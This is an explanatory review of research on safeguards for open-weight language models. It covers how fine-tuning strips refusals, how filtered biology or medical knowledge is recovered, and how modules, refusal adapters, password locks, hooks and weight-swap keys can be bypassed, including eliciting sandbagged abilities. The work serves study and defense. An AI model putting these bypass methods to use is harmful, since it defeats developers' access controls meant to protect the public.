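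Defenses did better when Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data and tuned the defenses against it. Under those conditions, Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength adapter training, every configuration they tried ended at 0.82 or above. The weaker attack resembles what a customer might slip past a company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers. The company can cap the training steps and inspect the data, but nobody can impose those limits on a person who has the weights.

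TamperBench tests only whether refusals last, and does not assess models that never learned the dangerous material. Even if an automated judge rates an answer as specific and convincing, the answer may not work.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

A developer that accepts that refusals will fail can estimate before release how dangerous the model would be if someone removed them and trained it further for harm. Wallace and colleagues tried to do this for gpt-oss-120b. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve an existing model but could not build such a model from scratch. OpenAI then played the attacker, using its own best training methods, which few real attackers could match.

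The team trained one copy further in biology, using expert material and practice with a web browser. They trained another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string. They then compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of OpenAI's hosted o3 to measure marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models already make possible. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" in both fields. In biology, High means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

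On OpenAI's four biology tests, the harmfully trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and trailed it on the others. It did well on written questions about biological expertise but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, ran four further tests and found it about level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Much of the improvement over the released model came from no longer refusing requests and from using a browser. On most tests, some other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss.

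Cyber training barely improved the model's hacking ability. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks that require a chain of steps, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The models failed mostly for general reasons, such as giving up early or mismanaging time, which cyber training didn't fix. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code offline could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

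According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field even after this training. The finding contributed to the decision to publish.

The study is a better guide to release than a count of refusals because it tests the model that an attacker would use. Its estimate is still a lower bound, because the training sets were fairly small, the tools around the model were basic, and the team did not try adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. The other open-weight models in the comparison received no harmful training, so their worst-case scores would be higher. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this, and it means that gpt-oss probably added less risk than the raw scores suggest.

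If each developer compares its model only with the last one published, total risk can reach a dangerous level even though each release adds little. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this, and expect that even small open-weight models may reach High if progress continues. The August 2025 verdict covers only one model and the attackers of that time, and better training methods may later draw more capability from the same weights.

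### Deep Ignorance and filtered training data

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, says that researchers turned to data filtering partly because refusals are fragile. In the largest controlled experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data.

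Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for biological keywords, using a list that another language model compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. Documents with fewer than two keywords, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training set. A small classifier then checks whether the rest concern dangerous biology or merely share its vocabulary. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that training took. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more keywords, 8.42% of those in the main training phase. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

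O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the test right, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not visibly drop.

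The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter had removed. The filtered models remained substantially resistant and withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which had undone circuit breaking, taught them no biology. One would expect this if the knowledge were absent and not just suppressed, although Rosati, Carbo and their co-authors dispute that missing information is enough to make a model resistant.

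Running 10,000 steps takes relatively little computing. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, and O'Brien and colleagues say that running it for longer would add little cost. They see the data as a bigger obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and text about real weapons would presumably be harder to collect than a harmless substitute. This argument is plausible for knowledge that few people have written down, but weaker where the relevant papers are already public. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that nobody understands well how the effort spent on a dataset relates to the harm a model can learn from it.

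The filtered models failed a simpler test, because they could use facts supplied with a question even though they had never learned them. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the matching abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the supplied text, so the two methods complement each other. But no defense in the study withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with the supplied text.

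O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it without a model's help. This limits the harm a model can add when the answer is in one abstract. A more capable model might add more, because it might combine hundreds of papers that a novice could not follow.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology instead of real biology. It didn't work, and the false documents often raised scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because any text about biology made the models better at guessing.

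### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After training both models not to refuse, they found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as expected from its general ability.

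The two results conflict less than they seem. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their filter caught, while OpenAI kept half of the datasets in question, and half of a very large collection may still repeat most facts many times. The gpt-oss comparison also provides little evidence about OpenAI's separate filter for hazardous material, since the models were distinguished by the halving. The two models differed in other ways too, whereas *Deep Ignorance* compared models of identical design. Casper and colleagues take the gpt-oss result as a sign that the effect of filtering depends on how a developer carries it out, and they complain that developers rarely publish enough detail to compare filters.

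How well filtering works also depends on what it targets. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can pick up from almost anything. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has done poorly on some narrow scientific topics, and that its effect on offensive hacking, which overlaps heavily with defensive work, is still an open question.

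### How much text restores the missing knowledge

Two more recent experiments use medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases and kept the rest of each document. They measured how much less training computation an unfiltered model needed to match the filtered model's grasp of medical text. At 1.8 billion weights, it needed 7,000 times less. When they removed whole documents instead, the factor was only about 30. Both factors grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers considering much larger models.

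But those figures describe the model before anyone tampers with it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much medical text it takes to train a filtered model to predict medical research papers as well as an unfiltered one. Their largest model, with about 1 billion weights, needed 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The requirement did not rise with model size, since their smallest model, with 113 million weights, needed 130,000 tokens. Word-level filtering raised the requirement for the largest model to 230,000 tokens.

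Glarou and Jaggi's own method combines filtering with a reverse step every 50 training steps, which adjusts the model's weights to predict some of the removed medical documents worse. At 1 billion weights, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and this advantage grew with each increase in model size. When the pair instead applied an unlearning method after training, the attacker needed only 150,000 tokens. Working against a subject throughout training thus seems much more effective than trying to remove it at the end, although 2 million tokens is still a small amount of text.

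The 100,000 tokens in *DETER* are far fewer than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the two studies tested recovery differently. Predicting medical prose depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly, while WMDP-Bio tests particular facts. The models in *DETER* were also small, and the unfiltered ones probably knew little medicine, so the filtered ones had less to relearn. Neither number transfers directly to a large published model. Together, the studies show that a claim of resistance to fine-tuning means little unless it specifies what the attacker is trying to recover, and that public text can make recovery easy.

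### One limit for every user

Filtering training data cannot give different users different levels of access, because everyone downloads the same weights. A vaccine laboratory and an anonymous stranger get a model with the same gaps in virology. To fill those gaps, the laboratory has to collect data and train the model itself, which is the work that the developer hoped would deter an attacker.

Filtering can also harm legitimate users in neighboring fields. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, filtering out medicine hardly changed performance on general questions but noticeably worsened it on biology. Removing words instead of documents or using a more accurate classifier can reduce such losses, but some knowledge, such as how to write code that exploits a software flaw, is both dangerous and useful. Anthropic can offer this capability to vetted defenders through Mythos 5.1 and block it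 for others, whereas filtering the training data can't separate the two groups.

Refusals in published weights separate users by their willingness to use a modified model, not by whether they should have access. Anyone willing to fine-tune the model or download a copy that someone else has changed can get the restricted capability, while the published version still refuses a vetted professional.

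O'Brien and colleagues suggest one way to build a higher tier of access on a filtered model, using the weakness their reading test exposed. A company that hosts the model could give only trusted users access to a library of sensitive documents. A developer could try the same with published weights by sharing the library only with approved institutions. The control would then depend entirely on restricting the documents. It could not cover anything already in the open literature, and a leaked library would work with every copy of the model. The developer could also train a second, unfiltered model and keep it on its own servers, but this would require another full training run. Putting the sensitive knowledge in a separable module and withholding only that module would avoid the second run.

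## Experiments on withholding modules and adapters

A developer can train a model in separable parts, publish the part with general abilities, and withhold the parts with restricted abilities. For example, the public could download a working model with little knowledge of virology, while a vetted laboratory gets the same model plus a virology module.

The restricted knowledge is hard to keep in a separate part of the model. Ordinary training adjusts every weight on every document, so what a model learns about viruses spreads throughout the model, leaving no distinct part to remove afterward.

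### Sorting knowledge into modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) address this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* with a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Most of the team works at the company AE Studio, and two members work at Anthropic.

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which processes the tokens one at a time. GRAM keeps this block as a core and puts several much smaller blocks beside it, one for each restricted subject. If h is the input to the layer, the output is

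E_core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …

where each E is a block, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The rest of the network, including the attention layers that combine information from different tokens, also counts as core.

Each batch of training text has a label, and the label decides which weights change:

1. On virology text, the core and the virology module run together. The module always learns from the batch, but the core learns from it only some of the time, with a probability of 0.3 or 0.5 in the main experiments.
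2. On general text, the core runs and learns. In a random share of these batches, one module also runs and learns, so that the core works about equally well with and without modules attached.
3. Modules for other subjects stay off and don't change.

After training, the developer assembles a capability profile by choosing which modules to leave on, such as the core alone or the core with the virology module. To publish only the core, the developer deletes the modules from the file.

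### Comparison with separately filtered models

The obvious alternative is to train a separate model for each profile on data that excludes the restricted subjects. Roland and colleagues treat this as the gold standard and test how closely a single GRAM model approaches it. Their measure, the compute ratio, compares a model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. A model that predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 70% of the way through training scores 0.7 on virology. An ideal method would score at least 1 on permitted subjects and 0 on removed ones. However, a model that has never seen a virology paper still scores well above 0, presumably because much of the text in such papers is ordinary scientific English.

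The first test used two million synthetic children's stories and models with 26 million weights. Four of the 48 story topics went into modules.

| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Filtered core with a LoRA adapter per topic | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
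| MaxEnt, an unlearning method | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix, equal-sized modules without a large shared core | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM nearly matches filtering in every column. DEMix does badly because each module has to learn basic language from its own small share of the stories. In one sample, the prompt was a story about someone who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the module for alien stories on, the model continued with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it still wrote a coherent story, but about tiny robots working in the fields.

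The second test, which was closer to a real release, used models with 800 million parameters. They were trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again came close to the filtered models, with one training run instead of the five that filtering needed.

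A simpler method did about as well as GRAM here. Roland and colleagues trained a core on filtered data, froze it, and then trained one LoRA adapter for each restricted subject. When several subjects were on at once, however, the adapters interfered with each other and scores fell, while GRAM's virology score held steady even though it had never trained with all its modules running. A developer that plans to publish a core and give each customer a single module may therefore not need GRAM. The team warns that its small restricted datasets favored adapters, which may lack the capacity to learn from much larger datasets.

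GRAM has a clearer advantage when labels are missing, as they usually are in real training data. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels and trained models with 400 million weights. Filtering had to treat the unlabeled documents as general text, so the model still learned the restricted subjects and scored 0.85 on them. The adapter method did no better. GRAM, which ran and updated every module on unlabeled batches, scored 0.60. Its general ability was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering. Roland and colleagues suggest that once a module has specialized in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabeled virology papers. They haven't tested this directly, and they resized the core and modules to get good results in this setting. But if they're right, absorption is important for open-weight release, because a developer can't recall a published core after discovering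 that its filter missed half of the dangerous documents.

### Larger models and later fine-tuning

The team repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. In larger models, performance on the removed subjects fell further below the ordinary model's, while general ability stayed close to it. GRAM's results were similar to those of the filtered models at every size. The two largest sizes had only one training run each.

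Roland and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the subjects it lacked. For each subject, they trained on 512 passages, about half a million tokens, up to 200 times and kept the best result. GRAM resisted this fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. MaxEnt, which tries to suppress a subject after the model has learned it, mostly failed.

This attack was fairly weak. It used half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million, roughly 600 times as many, against their filtered models. The trend with model size also looks better than it is, because the attacker's token count stayed fixed while the training data grew. The attacker's tokens equal 1.3% of the text used to train each module at 800 million weights, but only about 0.2% at 5 billion. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this fraction shrinks, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the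 capability even from filtered models.

All these scores measure how well a model predicts text. Roland and colleagues didn't test whether the core could help someone with a virology task. They also didn't train the models to follow instructions, which developers do with almost every model they release for general use. They say they don't know whether this training would strengthen or weaken the separation.

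### The cost to general ability

A core that scores 0.94 on general text has in effect lost 6% of its training, though much of that loss may be avoidable. To save memory, developers often add up the corrections from several small batches before changing the weights. If some batches contain virology and others general text, the virology module receives corrections from both. When the team separated the corrections in a model with 200 million weights, the score on general text rose from 0.94 to 0.99 and the score on permitted subjects from 0.75 to 1.11. The score on removed subjects barely changed, at 0.69. This comparison used a single run.

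Separating restricted knowledge from the core also weakens the core. In the story models, the team varied how often the core learned from restricted text. When it never did, the core scored 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics. When it always did, the scores rose to 0.97 and 0.89, and a little fine-tuning brought the score on removed topics back to 0.97. A developer can therefore improve the core by letting it learn more restricted knowledge, but this is much riskier for published weights than for a hosted model.

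The developer also has to decide whether the public or licensed users should get the better general model. If modules never run on general text during training, the core scores 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module attached, which favors the public. If a module always runs on general text, the core comes to depend on it and scores 0.79 alone. That would be a poor choice here, because the developer publishes the core alone.

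Roland and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a restricted capability from a wanted one when the two overlap. For example, they trained their cybersecurity module on academic papers about security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, which defenders also need.

### Modules trained by different owners

GRAM requires one developer to have all the data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) show in *FlexOlmo* that separate organizations can train modules that fit the same public model. They wanted to let owners of confidential data contribute to a model without handing over their documents, but they also mention limiting sensitive material to particular users.

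FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer has several parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. A data owner adds an expert in three steps:

1. Take the public model, which has 7 billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens, and copy its feed-forward blocks to make a second expert.
2. Freeze the original expert and the attention layers. Train only the copy on private data, along with a short list of numbers that tells the router when to use it.
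3. Hand over the finished expert. The developer combines experts by stacking their router entries, and further joint training is optional.

Experts trained separately can work together because every owner trains against the same frozen model. The full version combined the public expert with seven others and had 37 billion weights, with 20 billion active for any token. The average score across 31 tasks rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4. The paper reports this as a 41% improvement, but those two averages imply 24%.

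Leaving out an expert removes all influence of its private dataset, since no other part of the model trained on it. When Shi and colleagues took out the news expert, the model got worse at news writing, but its performance on most other tasks hardly changed. The public model may still have much of the skill an expert adds, so a withheld module is worth protecting only if the published part can't do nearly as well without it. Withholding the mathematics expert would deny people a lot, because the public model scored 8.2 on mathematics and the full model scored 48.5. On news writing, the public model already scored 76.0 and the full model reached only 80.7.

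FlexOlmo also shows a weakness in any scheme of this kind, because the procedure that lets a hospital add an expert to a public model lets anyone else with suitable data do the same. Each expert was trained on 50 billion tokens, which is expensive, but one narrow skill might require far fewer.

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) uses a LoRA adapter, instead of a full expert, for each category of data. In the paper's example, a cardiologist and a finance officer at a hospital both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The system ranks the adapters by relevance to the question, removes any the user isn't permitted to use, and attaches the rest to a shared base model. The cardiologist gets an answer based on patient records, and the finance officer gets one based on the hospital's spending.

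The team trained adapters on pages from 21 websites, using four base models with about 7 billion weights each. It then gave the system the first half of a page and measured perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token, so lower is better.

| Base model | With the right adapter permitted | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 |
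| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2 | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 |

The gap is large, but the test favors the method. The pages came from the adapters' own training data, so the scores measure memory of particular documents rather than general skill. In the "without" condition, the system attached the next most relevant adapter, and a badly matched adapter may do worse than none. Combining adapters also made Gemma much worse, raising its perplexity from 3.1 with one adapter to 588 with two and 1,456 with three.

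AdapterSwap enforces permissions in the software that chooses adapters. If a hospital gave someone the base model and every adapter, that person could attach any of them. Once the model is distributed, the restriction holds only if each user receives only the adapters they are permitted to use.

### Adapters that subtract

GRAM, FlexOlmo and AdapterSwap add a capability to a model that lacks it, so a holder who is missing a part has a less capable model. An adapter can instead remove a capability that a model already has. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes such a system, designed for chatbot companies that want to sell features like mathematics or coding separately.

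The company trains one adapter per feature, and each adapter makes the model refuse requests for that feature. When a customer logs in, the server attaches the adapters for each feature the customer hasn't paid for. To make the refusals hard to bypass through prompting, the company repeatedly searches for the change to the model's internal activations that would best break the refusal, then trains the adapter to refuse despite that change.

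Adding several refusal adapters together made the model refuse everything, sometimes by repeating "sorry". Locket fixes this by limiting the strength of the combined change. In each layer, it takes the largest amount by which any single adapter can amplify a signal and multiplies it by a factor of at most 1 to set a cap. If the combined adapter can amplify a signal by more than the cap, Locket scales it down.

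He and colleagues tested four features: mathematics, database queries, summarization, and the general-knowledge questions of MMLU. Locking one feature reduced performance on it to zero in all three models tested. The strongest automated attack got past the lock in at most 5% of attempts, compared with 68% to 97% for models locked by a password in the prompt. When two, three or four features were locked together, every locked feature still scored zero, and unlocked features lost at most 7 percentage points. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, also scored zero on up to three locked features, while its MMLU score fell from 81% to 75%.

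Results got worse when the team locked as many as eight features, five of them neighboring academic subjects. With six locked, the model still answered 8% to 12% of questions in law, history and psychology correctly. With seven locked, accuracy in philosophy, the only subject still open, had fallen from 49% to 34%. A model that refuses questions in one subject evidently also refuses some in similar subjects.

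These are good results for a hosted service, but anyone who has the weights can bypass the lock by leaving out the adapter. Locket computes with W + ΔW, where W is the original model and ΔW is the combined refusal adapter. Without ΔW, the holder has W, with nothing locked. He and colleagues didn't test this, since they assume that customers can only send prompts, but it follows from a design that never changes the base model. The base models in their experiments were already published, so anyone could download the unlocked originals.

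A developer could add the adapter's weights ΔW to the base weights W and publish only the sum. The holder would then have no separate adapter to leave out, but the model would still contain the capability and would only have been trained to refuse to use it. He et al. cite earlier work in which fine-tuning reactivated locked features. An adapter that suppresses a capability therefore needs a server that always applies it, whereas with an adapter that adds a capability, the developer only has to keep the file private.

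Another design that depends on a server varies the rank of a model's weight matrices. A matrix can be factored into a sum of simple pieces, and the number of pieces in use is its rank. According to *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, Rauba and co-authors (2026) found that changing the rank while the model runs gives a smooth range of capability from a single set of weights. A provider could serve a weaker model to some users by using fewer pieces. This restricts access only if the provider runs the model, because anyone who has the full weights can use all the pieces. The provider could publish only some of the pieces, but lowering capability along a smooth scale doesn't obviously let anyone remove knowledge of virology and keep the rest.

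### Is a model with missing parts still open?

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* argues that withholding parameters to control access undermines the purpose of open-weight release. If the most interesting part stays on the developer's server, users still depend on the developer for it.

The objection has some force, but a GRAM core is a complete model that runs on its own, unlike a model whose developer has kept some of the layers. Researchers can examine every weight in it, companies can fine-tune it on their own documents, and hospitals can run it without sending patient data anywhere. Developers routinely publish one model while keeping a stronger one, and few people say this stops the published model from being open-weight. Withholding a module takes no more from the public than filtering the subject out for everyone, and it gives vetted users something they wouldn't otherwise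 have.

When a developer withholds the virology module, outside researchers can't check how dangerous it is, whether its boundary is sensible, or whether a defense works against it, unless the developer gives them access. A developer could also use safety as an excuse to withhold the capabilities that sell best. It would be fair to ask developers to say which subjects are missing from the core and who can apply for access to them. The proposed alternative, publishing every weight and withholding only a key, still leaves the public without the restricted capability.

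### When a module leaks

None of these studies simulated a leak, but an experiment by Roland and colleagues shows roughly what effect a leak would have. In their models with 800 million weights, they gradually turned a single module up from 0 to 1. The restricted capability rose to about the level of an ordinary model, and general ability didn't change. Someone with the published core would need only the leaked module file and the software to attach it, without any fine-tuning, data or special skill.

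A leaked module would work with every copy of its core, including copies downloaded years earlier. The developer could train its next core so that the module no longer fits, but the module would keep working with the old one. The developer could still withhold further modules, which matters if only one has leaked. Each module holds a separate subject, so a leaked virology module wouldn't unlock nuclear physics, whereas someone who steals a conventional model trained on everything gets all of it at once.

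The likelihood of a leak depends on how the developer gives vetted users access to the module. If the developer runs the module on its own server, it has only that server to secure. If it sends the file to 50 laboratories, any of them can leak it, so the protection depends on the security of the least careful laboratory.

A leaked module can also reveal some of its training data. Shi and colleagues gave models the opening words of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether they could reproduce the rest. A model trained on the mathematics data did so for 1.6% of the documents, FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert for 0.7%, and a model not trained on them for 0.1%. Those rates are low, but even 1% would be serious for patient records. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of private data use a training method with formal privacy guarantees. If a developer thinks a subject is too dangerous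 for any customer, filtering it out of the training data is safer than building a module, because there is no module to steal.

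## Experiments on keys that unlock part of a published model

A developer can also publish every weight and withhold only a key, a secret that unlocks a capability already contained in the published weights. Researchers could then inspect the whole model, and an approved customer would need only a password or a small file. But everyone who downloads the model also gets the locked capability, and can spend as long as they like trying to unlock it without the key. How hard this is depends largely on whether the key is text in the prompt, an input to software that runs alongside the model, or a rearrangement of the weights themselves.

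### Passwords in the prompt

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. They wanted to know whether safety testers could bring out abilities that a model doesn't normally show, so they hid abilities behind the password and then tried to recover them without it. Although they weren't studying access control, someone who has a published model's weights and wants a locked capability without the key faces the same problem.

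To lock a model, the team fine-tuned it on a mixture of two datasets:

D = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}

Here x is a question. The weak answers come from a much smaller model, and the strong ones usually come from a version of the larger model tuned for the task. In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion weights learned to write code as poorly as Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion, unless the password appeared before and after the question.

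Fine-tuning broke these locks easily. On tasks with long written answers, such as coding and mathematics, training on a single correct solution without the password often restored most of the hidden ability. Restoring it on MMLU's multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written solution gives the model more to learn from than one letter does, and is harder to memorize.

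One solution is often enough because the locked model could already program, and the locking had only tied that ability to the password. Training on a correct answer without the password seems to make the model give strong answers in general. When the team trained on problems from one area of mathematics, ability in the other areas came back too. This mostly held even when each area had its own password, although locks with several passwords were weaker to begin with. Results on MMLU varied by subject.

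An attacker may not have good examples. When the team trained the locked model on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, it ended up better than Llama-7B but well short of its full ability. The team also tried training without example answers. In each of 50 rounds, the locked model attempted 640 problems, a program checked the results, and the team trained the model on the best 64. This recovered most of the ability in coding, where the locked model was sometimes right by luck. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so weak that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to learn from. Making the public version very weak therefore leaves an attacker without example answers fewer correct solutions to train on, but it made little difference to an attacker with good examples.

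Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether adding these locks at the end of training had made them weak. They trained very small models, with 18 million weights, on a toy task of applying simple functions to a list of numbers. Models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning, but the amount was still small.

The team made no special effort to strengthen its locks, so a determined developer might build somewhat stronger ones. But larger models don't seem to be harder to unlock. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) recovers hidden abilities from eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights about as well as fine-tuning does.

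### SudoLM

*SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a key to control access. In its example, licensed doctors, but not the public, can ask a model about prescription drugs. The key is a string of ten random tokens that the authorized user puts in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message.

The training data pairs each question with a preferred answer and a rejected one. If a question concerns the restricted subject and the key is present, the preferred answer is a detailed reply and the rejected one is a refusal. Without the key, the two change places. For questions on other subjects, a detailed reply is always preferred. With the key λ present, the loss for a restricted question x is

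−log σ( β log [f(y₊|λ,x) / f₀(y₊|λ,x)] − β log [f(y₋|λ,x) / f₀(y₋|λ,x)] )

where y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ the rejected one, f the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and f₀ the probability from a frozen earlier copy. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than they were in the frozen copy.

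Liu and colleagues tested this on medical questions from an online forum. A version built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered or refused correctly 99.8% of the time. With the key, its answers scored 92.5, slightly above the 91.8 from ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. In another test, the restricted facts concerned 20 invented authors. Accuracy was 94.8%, but a model that ignored the key would have scored 91% because most of the questions were about unrestricted authors.

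Liu and colleagues tested only one attack, which was guessing the key. They tried ten random keys at each of three lengths, and the model refused every time. This is unsurprising, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, allows about 10^45 keys of ten tokens. But someone who holds the weights has no reason to guess, because the model without its key just refuses, and fine-tuning removes refusals. Liu and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, but Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest that training on a few answered questions would restore much of the locked ability. In the medical test, a holder wouldn't need even those questions, because the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which anyone can download, scored 81.2 on the same test.

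### A scrambler that runs beside the weights

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) adds a scrambling step to the password. A model's last layer turns its final activations, H, into probabilities for the next token. Just before that layer, K-OTG runs a piece of software, called a hook, that multiplies H by a matrix. The matrix shuffles the columns of H, flips some signs and applies a few reflections. These operations lose no information, but the last layer can no longer turn the result into useful probabilities. If the request includes the right key, the hook applies the inverse matrix and the model answers normally. Otherwise the server returns a fixed message that the request is blocked.

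Khan gave each of three roles (general use, code and mathematics) its own key. On Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights and a smaller Qwen model, the right key unlocked its role on at least 91% of prompts, and a wrong key worked on at most 10%. The hook slowed both models by about 40%. The tests used only 20 examples for each benchmark.

This scheme relies on code that a holder of the weights can omit. The hook draws a new matrix for every request, yet authorized users got exactly the same answers whichever matrix it drew. That can happen only if the scrambling cancels out and the last layer receives the model's ordinary activations. Someone running the weights without the hook would get those activations directly. The only protection left in the weights would be the model's training to print the block message when the prompt has no key, which is another refusal. Khan's stated assumptions include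 that the hook is present, that nobody can bypass it, and that the server's secret stays safe. These are reasonable for a company running its own server, but publishing the weights breaks the first two.

### A key made of swaps

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* proposes a tiered language model, in which the key is a list of instructions for rearranging the published weights, rather than text or extra software. The team, mainly from McGill University and the research institute Mila, wanted an access control that fine-tuning and clever prompts would not bypass.

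Each entry in the key swaps two attention heads or two neurons that are in different layers. For example, one entry might swap a head in layer 2 with a head in layer 9, and another might swap a neuron in layer 4 with one in layer 11. Each layer has several attention heads, and each feed-forward block has thousands of neurons. A neuron responds to some pattern in the activations and adds something to them.

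Swapping two heads means exchanging the rows of the weight matrices that produce their queries, keys and values (the numbers a head uses to look things up) and the matching columns of the matrix that carries their output. Swapping two neurons means exchanging one row of the input matrix and one column of the output matrix. Every weight keeps its value and only changes position. But a unit that moves from layer 4 to layer 11 gets different input and acts at a later stage, so the model computes something else.

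The team's smaller model has 180 million weights. Its key lists 2 swaps of heads and 878 swaps of neurons, which together move about 5% of the weights. Applying the key takes about a millisecond, and applying it again reverses the swaps.

Let θ be the published weights and K(θ) the same weights after the key has swapped some of them. The public configuration is the model with weights θ, and the keyed configuration is the model with weights K(θ). S is the set of weights that the key moves, and R is the set of remaining weights.

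### An existing model can't be fitted with a key

Randomly swapping weights in a finished model damages it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train the rearranged version to do something secret. When the team randomly swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary published model, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25%, and the swaps removed roughly half of the model's margin over guessing.

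Further training repaired only part of the damage. The team took an ordinary model with 180 million weights, applied a key and fine-tuned the moved weights on Spanish text. The model's English loss (a measure of prediction error) started above 5, compared with about 3.1 for a tiered model of the same size. Fine-tuning lowered the loss, but never to the tiered model's level.

A developer therefore has to choose the key before pretraining, the main training run in which a model learns language. Developers can't add a key to an existing model, at least not without a lot of compute. The team doesn't report trying a long second round of pretraining that could change every weight, which might work but would take far more compute than fine-tuning.

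### Training both configurations

Joint pretraining gives the developer two working models in one set of weights. Both configurations read the same public text and try to predict the next token. Write ℓ(θ) for the public configuration's prediction error and ℓ(K(θ)) for the keyed configuration's. The gradient, which tells the training software how to adjust each weight, depends on whether the key moves that weight:

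for weights in S: ∇ℓ(K(θ))

for weights in R: ½∇ℓ(θ) + ½∇ℓ(K(θ))

The weights in R learn from both configurations equally, while the weights in S learn only from the keyed one. The public configuration still runs with the S weights in place, but its errors don't update them. To predict well, it has to rely mostly on R and work regardless of the effect S has. This helps in the next stage, when the developer changes S to store the restricted capability.

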